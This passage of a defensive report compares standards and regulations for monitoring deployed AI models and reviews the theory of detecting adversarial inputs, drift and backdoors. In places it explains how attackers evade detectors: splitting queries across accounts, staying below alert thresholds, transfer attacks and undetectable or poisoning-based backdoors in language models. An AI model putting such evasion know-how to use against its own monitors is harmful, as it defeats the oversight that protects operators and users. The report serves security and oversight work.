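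The NCSC also mentions inputs that exploit data preparation, such as image cropping and resizing. Many image classifiers shrink a picture before processing it, and an attacker can arrange the pixels so that the shrunken version shows something different from the original. A moderator who opened the original file would see nothing wrong. To investigate, the provider needs a record of what the model received, just as the insurer needed the hidden text in the résumés.

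The NCSC's guidelines call for model providers to take responsibility for the security of customers who build on their models, because those customers seldom have the visibility or expertise to assess the risks. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell customers and advise them on safe use. It should also give them high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. An insurer whose provider did this would have less to negotiate. The logs are also a target for attackers, and the NCSC wants providers to treat them as sensitive data.

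### The UK Code and the ETSI standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on these guidelines. The whole Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It assigns most provisions to Developers, who create or adapt a model, or to System Operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure. A company that builds a model for its own use has both roles.

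Principle 12 covers monitoring in four provisions:

- System Operators shall log system and user actions, to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (12.1).
- System Operators should analyse the logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs and to detect anomalies, breaches or unexpected behaviour, for example from drift or poisoning (12.2).
- Operators and Developers should monitor the internal states of their systems where this would help them to address threats (12.3).
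- Operators and Developers should monitor performance over time so that they can detect changes that could affect security (12.4).

The Code requires only the first, so an operator could meet its monitoring requirements without ever reading its logs. The phrase "system and user actions" is also vaguer than the NCSC's request that providers record inputs. A bank could record that a shop submitted a payment and that the model returned a score, leave out the payment's details, and argue that it had logged both actions.

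The Code covers adversarial inputs under provision 2.2, which requires Developers and Operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and not under Principle 12. The UK government has in effect made resistance compulsory for anyone following the Code and left detection as advice. The case for this ordering depends on models reliably resisting such attacks, but the Code notes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

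Internal states are the values a model computes between receiving an input and producing an output. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't see them, so for rented models only the Developer can follow provision 12.3.

Other provisions of the Code cover some of the evidence an investigator would want. Developers shall keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts (2.3) and should log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model (8.3). They should also help operators evaluate model changes, for example through versioned access (11.3). This would help a customer whose scores shift overnight, but it is also only a recommendation. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives practical examples for the provisions, and organisations may use other solutions.

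The UK government always meant the Code to become an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and then as a full European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced in January. The European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), keeps the four monitoring provisions word for word and changes only their numbering.

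The promotion gave the text more standing but did not make it binding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. ETSI also links the text's roles to those in the EU AI Act. A Developer can be a "provider", and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or a "provider" if it changes the system.

### Two catalogues of techniques

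An engineer who has to carry out "detect anomalies" needs more detail than these documents contain. Two public catalogues go further.

*ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated knowledge base from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems, along with mitigations and case studies. In the July 2026 release, the mitigation Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (M0015) involves detecting and blocking adversarial examples before the model processes them. Defenders examine the characteristics of each input and look for patterns of queries that suggest somebody is searching for a weakness. MITRE suggests statistical tests, a second model trained as a detector, consistency checks and comparison with the usual distribution of inputs.

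For language models, the corresponding entry, on guardrails (M0020), describes checks placed between a model and its users or tools. Among other things, guardrails screen prompts and retrieved documents for injected instructions, and MITRE wants operators to log each guardrail's decisions. A third entry, AI Telemetry Logging (M0024), covers the inputs and outputs of any deployed model. For an agent, it adds the intermediate steps, the data and tools the agent used, any installation commands, and the agent's identity.

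MITRE grades attack techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means researchers have shown the attack in a study, "Demonstrated" means somebody has carried it out against a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The entries for these three mitigations have no such grade, so a reader can't learn from them how well proven the detectors are.

The other catalogue is the AI Exchange, a guide hosted by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its *Input threats* page covers monitoring more fully than any of the other documents and discusses the limits of each control.

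**Monitoring use.** The log contains the time, the user, the input, the output, the model version, errors, and any filtering that the system applied. OWASP adds events in the model's history, such as a new version, a rollback, an edited prompt or a change to a detector. It recommends tamper-evident logs and notes that the same input to a model can produce different outputs. A signature over the output alone therefore proves little, and the operator should sign the output together with the input, the model version and the model's settings. For agents, OWASP also suggests logging the stated reasoning, but cautions that this text is itself an output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

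**Anomalous input.** This form of anomaly detection treats the training data as normal and looks for inputs that differ from it. The method of comparison depends on the type of data. For tabular data, OWASP recommends the Mahalanobis distance, among other measures. The distance is √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)), where *x* is the input, *μ* is the mean of the training data and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. For example, if a bank's customers usually spend more during the day than at night, a £900 payment at 4 a.m. will have a larger distance than a £900 payment during the day or a smaller payment at 4 a.m., both of which may be common. Another method examines a neural network's internal states, because an adversarial input may produce unusual ones.

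OWASP's guidance on this control is inconsistent. It first describes anomalous input as suspicious for every attack made through use of the model, since attackers "obviously behave differently than normal users do". It later warns that the method is often ineffective against evasion, because attackers design adversarial examples to resemble normal input. This warning fits the fraudster's payments better than the first statement does.

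The operator looks for patterns across a series of inputs. A run of small variations with a steadily changing score suggests that someone is searching for an evasion, as with the near-identical payments. Inputs spread evenly over every possibility suggest extraction, as with the copied house-valuation model.

An attacker can try to hide a search by sending unrelated requests in between. OWASP suggests comparing all the inputs within a period, not just consecutive ones. This can take a lot of computation, since 200 requests make 19,900 pairs and 10,000 make nearly 50 million, but clustering similar inputs can reduce the work. OWASP also acknowledges that attackers may divide their inputs among several identities.

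Rate limits give the detector more time. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week (167 hours) at one query a minute. But an attacker with fifty accounts could finish in three hours and twenty minutes unless the operator also capped total use. Neither control helps against a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the input on a similar model and sends only the finished version to the target.

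To catch a single adversarial input, the operator needs a detector that checks each input separately. One approach is to simplify the input, for example by smoothing an image, and run the model on both versions. If the outputs differ sharply, the model's output for the original may depend on fine details that an attacker added. OWASP warns that an attacker can craft an input that fools both the detector and the model.

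MITRE and OWASP both class logging as security work and detecting adversarial inputs as AI work. OWASP labels monitoring of use an "information security" control and the other three "AI engineer" controls. In a company where these are separate departments, somebody has to make sure the engineers' detector sends its alerts to the security analysts. Otherwise, it would be hard to follow OWASP's advice to correlate the signals from all the controls.

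### International standards

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. One control covers operation and monitoring. Another requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, at minimum while the system is in use. OWASP says the standard's guidance on operation and monitoring covers the same subject as OWASP's own control on monitoring use, "but on a high abstraction level". It also says that the logging and monitoring entries in ISO 27002, the general catalogue of security controls, contain no details on patterns of attack against models. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore weak evidence that a company would notice someone probing its model.

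ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, is meant to be more specific. It became a draft international standard in 2025. OWASP still marks anomalous input, series of inputs and the detection of single adversarial inputs as "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards".

### The EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only binding text in this comparison. Its monitoring duties apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on a system's purpose. The category includes software that filters job applications, so an insurer that screened résumés in the EU would have to comply. It also includes credit scoring, but the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that entry, so the bank's fraud model would probably fall outside these duties, even though criminals attack such models for money. An ordinary spam filter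 is not high-risk either.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system could present a risk, and must support the monitoring duties elsewhere in the Act. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For the insurer's model, the provider decides which events are relevant, and the article does not expressly mention résumé text.

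Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets no retention period, although OWASP cites it as an example of rules that expect records to go back several years. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company that kept logs for only six months would have none from the start of a poisoning attack that it discovered after a year.

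**Article 15(5)**, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Detecting adversarial inputs is therefore a legal duty, although "where appropriate" leaves considerable room for argument. The article does not mention prompt injection, but an injected instruction could count as an input designed to make the model err.

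The scope of "unauthorised third parties" is also debatable. The man who sold résumés used a form the insurer had opened to the public. He had permission to submit a résumé but not to manipulate the score, and his lack of permission to manipulate it seems the more natural basis for applying the article.

**Article 72** requires a provider to systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Compliance includes meeting the cybersecurity requirement, so a provider could not properly monitor accuracy alone. Some of the data may come from deployers, who must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks under Article 26. An insurer that built its own model would be both provider and deployer.

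None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers were due to comply from August 2026 in most cases, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

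Companies would normally demonstrate compliance through harmonised standards. If the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, though the standard looks like a natural candidate for harmonisation. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took on a separate cybersecurity standard for the Act, draft prEN 18282. They had not finished it by November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement partly because the standards were late.

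### Outcomes without thresholds

None of these documents contains a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate. A company could cite a detector that catches 90% of attacks, or one that catches 2%, as its measure for detecting adversarial inputs. An auditor can confirm that the logs exist and that somebody receives the alerts, but has no figure for judging whether the detector works.

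The usual reply is that the right threshold depends on the use, and this is true for false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the insurer with 3,000 résumés a month would get about 30 false alerts a month, which one analyst could handle. A bank that scored two million payments a day would get 20,000 a day. To reduce that to 20, the bank would need a rate of 0.001 per cent. At that rate, the insurer would get a false alert about once every three years, but it would probably miss attacks that it had the capacity to investigate. The harm from missing an attack or blocking an honest user also varies by use.

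OWASP gives a procedure for setting the detector's threshold rather than a fixed number. The operator tests the detector on normal use and chooses a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate acceptable. This is sensible, but the operator also needs to run attacks against the system and count how many the detector catches.

The reply therefore justifies omitting a common number, but not a duty to measure. Regulators could require each organisation to state its detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, the attacks it used in the test and the reasons for its threshold. The AI Act already has a similar rule for the model itself. Article 15(3) requires a provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Detection rates measured against known attacks may be a poor guide to performance against an adaptive attacker, but declaring them would at least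 give a customer or an auditor something to question.

### The provisions side by side

In the table, "named" means that the text mentions adversarial inputs as something to detect.

| Text | Status | What to log | Adversarial inputs named? | Performance level for the detector? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines | Voluntary | Inputs, within privacy law | Yes, as an option | No | Provider |
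| UK government Code | Voluntary | System and user actions | No, only as attacks to withstand | No | Operator logs and analyses; developer shares the monitoring of internal states and performance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | As in the UK Code | As in the UK Code | No | As in the UK Code |
| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Inputs and outputs; for agents, also steps, data access, tools and identity | Yes | No | Not assigned to one party |
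| OWASP AI Exchange | Voluntary | User, time, input, output, model version, filtering, tool calls | Yes | No, but a procedure for choosing a threshold | Provider, or deployer if better placed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Event logs, at least during use | Not covered, according to OWASP | No | The organisation seeking certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Yes, "where appropriate" | No | Provider builds in logging and detection and monitors after sale; deployer monitors use; both keep logs |

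## What theory says a detector can and cannot do

An organisation that has to choose its own detection and false-positive rates needs some idea of which values are achievable. Mathematical results give part of the answer, but they all rest on assumptions, and an organisation can sometimes avoid a limit by counting different events or collecting different data.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's model receives one million queries a day, ten of them hostile. The detector has a true-positive rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On an average day it flags 9.9 hostile queries and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.9, or just under 1 per cent, so an analyst opens about a hundred alerts for each attack she finds.

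A better true-positive rate would hardly help. If the detector caught every attack, she would find ten in 1,010 alerts. Almost all the alerts come from the 999,990 harmless queries, so precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

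A detector's precision is *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*), where *π* is the share of events that are hostile, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. People who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" tend to ignore *π*, the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to computer security. He imagined a small office network that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouped into events of ten records, two events in every 100,000 were hostile. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66 per cent, and one that caught only 70 per cent would have a precision of 58 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the precision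 of a detector that caught every intrusion would fall to about 2 per cent. The anomaly detectors whose published results he compared had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for his example.

He also had to guess how many false alarms a person would put up with. Nobody had studied this in security staff, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false.

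Such low rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.001 per cent, a tester would need to run about 300,000 independent harmless queries without any false alerts. A test of 3,000 queries would be too small, because even a detector with ten times that false-positive rate would probably raise no false alerts in it.

The values that go into the formula are open to argument, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. On a service that attackers probe constantly, 1 per cent of queries might be hostile. The company's detector would then flag 9,900 attacks and 990 harmless queries, a precision of 91 per cent. Low precision also matters less if responding to an alert takes little effort. A bank could ask cardholders to confirm suspicious payments by text message, and it might accept sending a thousand unnecessary messages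 a day to stop ten thefts. The 50 per cent target makes most sense when a person has to investigate every alert.

The share of passed queries that are harmless can be falsely reassuring, because attacks are rare. For this detector the share is more than 99.9999 per cent, but it would be 99.999 per cent even for a detector that never raised an alert.

### Pooling alerts over an account

The company could judge accounts instead of single queries. Suppose 10,000 accounts send 100 queries each a day, and one of them sends all ten hostile queries. Flagging every account with at least one alert would help little, because an honest account has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false alert among its hundred queries. The company would flag about 950 honest accounts a day.

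If the company flagged an account only after four alerts in a day, an honest account would have a daily chance of less than 1 in 250,000 of being flagged, so the company would wrongly flag about one account a month. The hostile account would almost certainly reach four alerts. Precision would rise from 1 per cent to over 95 per cent with the same detector. Even if the detector caught only half of the hostile queries, the company would flag the hostile account 83 per cent of the time.

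This improvement depends on false alarms being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that 1 per cent of the accounts belong to people who write in a rare dialect, and that the detector flags a tenth of their harmless messages and nobody else's. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1 per cent, but each of those hundred accounts produces about ten false alerts a day, so nearly all of the hundred pass the threshold of four. The company would flag about 99 honest customers alongside the one attacker, and the detector's precision would be back at 1 per cent. Before relying on pooled alerts, the company should check whether its false alarms cluster in particular accounts.

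Pooling also fails if an attack produces too few inputs to pool. A prompt injection may need only one email, and a transfer attack only one query. An attacker can also split hostile queries among several accounts, or learn the threshold and stop at three a day. An honest business that sends 20,000 queries a day would trigger about 20 false alerts, so the company has to adjust for volume, and an attacker can then dilute hostile queries with harmless ones.

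The base-rate problem remains when the unit becomes a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that because hackers are such a small proportion of users, a user flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be honest than hostile. The paper proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. Waiting suits the theft of a model over several weeks better than an injection that has already forwarded ten invoices. Axelsson similarly noted that an intruder using a stolen identity might leave many more than ten records, so his figures fit brief attacks better than long ones.

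### Anomalies and attacks

The company's 99 per cent true-positive rate was the share of attacks detected. An anomaly detector is built to find unusual events, so the share of attacks it detects depends on how many attacks are unusual.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why operators had adopted so few of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers had published. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns from ordinary activity alone and treats everything else as suspicious. This would be safe only if the examples covered all ordinary activity, and network traffic is far too varied for that.

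They also described a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and a useful report. A detector can flag unusual traffic, but an analyst needs to know what it means, and that often depends on local rules. File sharing might be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank. The insurer's alert for similar résumés has the same problem, since either the résumé seller or students with a shared template could trigger it.

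Normal input is easier to describe for a fraud model than for a network, because a fraud model receives the same few dozen fields every time. A chatbot's input is probably more varied. Operators of either model can also generate their own attacks and train a detector on both normal inputs and attacks. This turns anomaly detection into ordinary classification, but the detector may miss attacks unlike the ones they generated.

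Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for anomaly detection. They recommended choosing a narrow target, understanding the threat, and finding out why the detector flags what it flags. A bank that followed this advice might look only for runs of near-identical payments whose fraud scores steadily fall. Few honest shops would produce that pattern, so such an anomaly comes much closer to being evidence of an attack.

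### Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial examples and refusing to classify them is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier, after struggling to build classifiers that give the right answer on these inputs.

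His theorem needs a measure of distance between inputs, such as the total change in an image's pixel values. A classifier is robust at distance *ε* on an original input if it correctly labels that input and every altered version within *ε* of it. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance *ε* if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within *ε*.

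Tramèr turns a detector that is robust at *ε* into a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2. The classifier runs the detector on its input and uses the label if the detector gives one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within *ε*/2 of that input until it finds something the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has altered an original input *x* by at most *ε*/2 to make *x̂*. The search will always find an input the detector accepts, because the detector accepts *x* itself, which lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂*. If the search finds some other input *x′* first, *x′* is also within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, so it is within *ε* of *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted *x′*, so its label for *x′* must be correct.

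Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 gives a detector robust at *ε*. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within *ε*/2. It may also reject some harmless originals that the classifier labelled correctly but not robustly.

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, since searching every nearby input to a neural network is generally intractable, but it can help buyers check claims about detectors. A vendor might claim that a detector handles 90 per cent of images under any alteration up to a certain size. If that is true, a slow classifier could correctly label 90 per cent of images under alterations up to half that size. A buyer can compare that figure with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers that researchers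 have built.

Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the implied classifier was far better than any known one. One detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs at a distance where the best classifier reached 30 per cent. Tramèr thinks the inventors are more likely to have overestimated their detectors than to have made unreported breakthroughs, mainly because most of them tested only against attacks that did not adapt. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors. For defences with mathematically proven robustness, detectors and classifiers matched to within about two percentage points after he allowed for the factor of two.

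A strong detector would imply nothing surprising if slow classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, and Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether they are. He points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. The theorem is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of claims of strong detection, though it can't prove any particular claim false.

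The theorem also leaves out several cases that matter to a monitoring team. It does not cover a sticker placed on a road sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size, which counts a block of changed pixels, does not behave like a distance. It also fits prompt injection poorly, because an attacker can add as much text as the system accepts. The theorem assumes a detector that judges one input at a time, so it sets no limit on detectors that examine an account's history. A detector that fails in the worst case may still catch careless attackers, and it can be worth running if the team does not rely on it to stop adaptive ones.

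### When nobody can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is a seemingly more modest goal, which is to identify inputs unlike the training data. It is difficult because the detector must learn to do this from ordinary data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a method could do so reliably in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

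A detection problem is called learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of ordinary data grows, for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection. It is not learnable if the collection includes every possible pair.

Overlap between the two distributions is enough to cause this. Suppose that honest customers sometimes make large foreign payments at night, and that a new type of fraud consists of similar payments. If such fraud is very rare, the detector should accept these payments. If it is common, the detector should flag them. The training data contains only honest payments, so it looks the same in both cases. The detector must therefore behave the same way in both, and will do badly in one. Changing the alert threshold doesn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUC, which doesn't depend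 on a threshold and measures only how often the detector ranks an ordinary input above an unfamiliar one.

Fang and colleagues showed that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make the problem learnable for most practical detectors, including neural networks of a fixed size. Suppose a bank has records of a thousand honest payments, none of them between £120.10 and £120.40. A payment of £120.25 could be an ordinary amount that nobody happened to spend, or it could belong to a type of fraud that uses only amounts in that gap. More data would narrow the gaps but not close them all.

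They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but they found conditions under which the problem is learnable. For example, it is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough, or when unfamiliar images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both subject and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on standard tests. Fang and colleagues had required the same amount of data to be enough for every distribution in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered a weaker requirement that lets some distributions need more data than others. Even then, separation between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs wasn't enough to make the problem learnable, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and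 colleagues. The problem is learnable if a gap of known width always separates the two kinds of input, or if they do not overlap and at least one distribution is sufficiently smooth.

When the width of the gap is known, their detector accepts an input if it lies within that width of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all unfamiliar inputs are farther than that from any ordinary one. It raises false alarms on ordinary inputs far from any training example, but these become rarer as the training data grows.

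This works for accidents, such as a chest X-ray sent to a model that classifies skin photographs. It is much less reliable against an attacker, who can choose an input inside the gap, as the fraudster did. There can also be too little data. Ten features with ten ranges each have ten billion combinations, and although real customers occupy only a small part of that space, a new customer may easily land in a part with no examples.

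### Accuracy without correct answers

Detecting an attack through a drop in the model's accuracy requires the correct answers, which in a live system often arrive late or never. A bank, for example, learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder complains, perhaps a month later. Until then it has only the model's inputs and scores, and in general it cannot infer a fall in accuracy from them.

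Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments a day, and 500 of them are purchases of £50 gift cards. The fraud model approves all 500, and normally five are fraudulent. Then a gang begins buying the same cards from the same shops at the same times of day. Honest demand happens to fall by the same amount, so the total stays at 500, but 200 of the purchases are now fraudulent. The model still approves them all, so it makes 195 more mistakes a day, and its accuracy drops by almost two percentage points.

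The inputs have not changed, so neither have the scores the model computes from them. Any test that uses only inputs and scores must therefore give the same result before and after the gang arrives. Either it misses the fall in accuracy, or it would have raised an alarm when nothing was wrong. A test for changed inputs can also report harmless drift, for example when a holiday changes the inputs a great deal but the model remains just as accurate.

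A bank can estimate a model's accuracy without new labels if it makes further assumptions. A common one is that the mix of inputs may change but the correct answer for each kind of input does not. For example, if a model is 99 per cent accurate on domestic payments and 90 per cent on foreign ones, and the foreign share rises from 10 to 30 per cent, its overall accuracy should fall from 98.1 to 96.3 per cent. The bank can calculate this without waiting for complaints if its old labelled data includes enough payments of each kind. But it can't confirm the assumption from unlabelled data, and the assumption failed when the gang changed the correct answer for gift-card purchases.

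Finding the correct answers for a sample of payments is more reliable. If investigators checked 1,000 random payments and the model was about 98 per cent accurate, they could estimate its accuracy to within about one percentage point. That would probably reveal the gang's arrival, but the checks cost money, and a smaller attack could change the accuracy by less than the margin of error.

### Backdoors

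A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a secret trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable from queries alone. A company that buys a model therefore can't rule out a backdoor by querying it, even many times.

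*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that gives defenders some help in a narrower case, where the attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn the same triggers.

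In experiments on four language models, Kaneko compared an easy secret rule with a cryptographically hard one. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easy rule, but both stayed at chance with the hard one.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do not depend on poisoned labels alone, so their theorem still holds. Kaneko's result also applies late in an investigation. The defender needs the model's weights and many inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, which in practice come from deliberate test attacks or analysis after an incident. With these, the defender can work out the rule and block unused triggers as well as those in the log. Kaneko does not claim that the method would reveal an unsuspected backdoor. A customer who rents a model over the internet cannot use the method, because they have no access to the weights.

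## Experiments on detecting drift and changed model behaviour

A team that monitors a deployed model usually compares the model's recent activity with its activity in an earlier period. The team first chooses a reference window, such as the four weeks after a bank last checked its fraud model. It logs the model's inputs and scores, and adds the correct answers when they become known. Every day, software compares the reference window with a live window, such as the past seven days, and raises an alert if the two differ by more than a threshold. An analyst then investigates whether the cause is a broken data feed, a new group of customers, an update to the model or an attack.

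This method works without knowledge of any particular attack, but it needs a clean reference window, which practitioners often find hard to establish. If the bank's four-week window includes a fraud campaign, the software treats that fraud as normal.

### Types of drift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three changes in a medical model's data:

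- Input drift, or covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. For example, a hospital may begin to treat older patients.
- Label drift, or label shift: the mix of correct answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer do not. In winter, more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- Concept drift: the correct answers for given inputs change, but the mix of inputs does not. New medical guidelines can cause this.

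For an input *X* with correct answer *Y*, input drift changes P(*X*) but not P(*Y*|*X*), label drift changes P(*Y*) but not P(*X*|*Y*), and concept drift changes P(*Y*|*X*) but not P(*X*).

Real changes often involve more than one kind of shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations alter its symptoms.

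An attack can also cause any of the three types of drift. Extraction queries change the mix of inputs, a wave of ordinary fraud raises the share of fraudulent payments, and the gang that bought the same gift cards as honest customers caused concept drift. An analyst can use the type of drift to decide where to look, but not to determine whether someone caused it deliberately.

### The population stability index

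The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift, especially in credit scoring. To compute it, a team sorts the values of a feature, such as payment size, into bins. If *p* is a bin's share of the reference window and *q* is its share of the live window, the PSI is the sum of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*) over all bins. It is zero when the shares are identical.

| Payment | Reference share *p* | Live share *q* | (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*) |
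|---|---|---|---|
| Under £50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| £50 to £200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over £200 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a rule of thumb for the population stability index, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. The choice between the two upper thresholds is largely a matter of convention.

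Fixed thresholds also do not account for sample size. If a team draws two windows of 100 payments from the same population and uses ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. With a million payments in each window, the average is about 0.00002. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, which lets a team test whether a value is larger than chance would explain.

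For security, the main difficulty is that drift statistics of this kind miss rare attacks, even in large samples. Suppose a bank receives a million payments in its live window, including ten hostile payments of over £200 in place of ten small ones. The live shares become 0.49999, 0.3 and 0.20001, and the index is 0.0000000007. Chance variation between two windows of that size without hostile payments would be several thousand times larger. To push the index above 0.1, an attacker would have to move about 127,000 payments from the lowest bin to the highest. These statistics can still reveal a broad change, such as a large extraction campaign.

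However, the index is infinite if a bin is empty in one window and occupied in the other. A single payment in a previously unused category would therefore trigger an alert, whether it resulted from an attack or a typing error.

The bank could do better by calculating the index separately for each shop. If the criminal's shop sends only 40 payments a week, ten hostile ones are a quarter of the total. The same move from the lowest bin to the highest would then give an index of about 0.38. Chance alone would give an average of about 0.05 with a large reference window. But a bank that tests 10,000 shops every week will also get high values for some honest shops by chance.

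### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two windows. In a permutation test, one such test, the software pools the records from both windows, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and measures the difference again. It repeats this several thousand times. If 1 per cent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The team raises an alert when the p-value falls below a limit, often 0.05. This limit is also the test's false-positive rate.

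The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative distributions of reference and live data and uses the largest gap between them. For example, if 62 per cent of reference payments but only 48 per cent of live payments are under £50, the gap at £50 is 14 percentage points.

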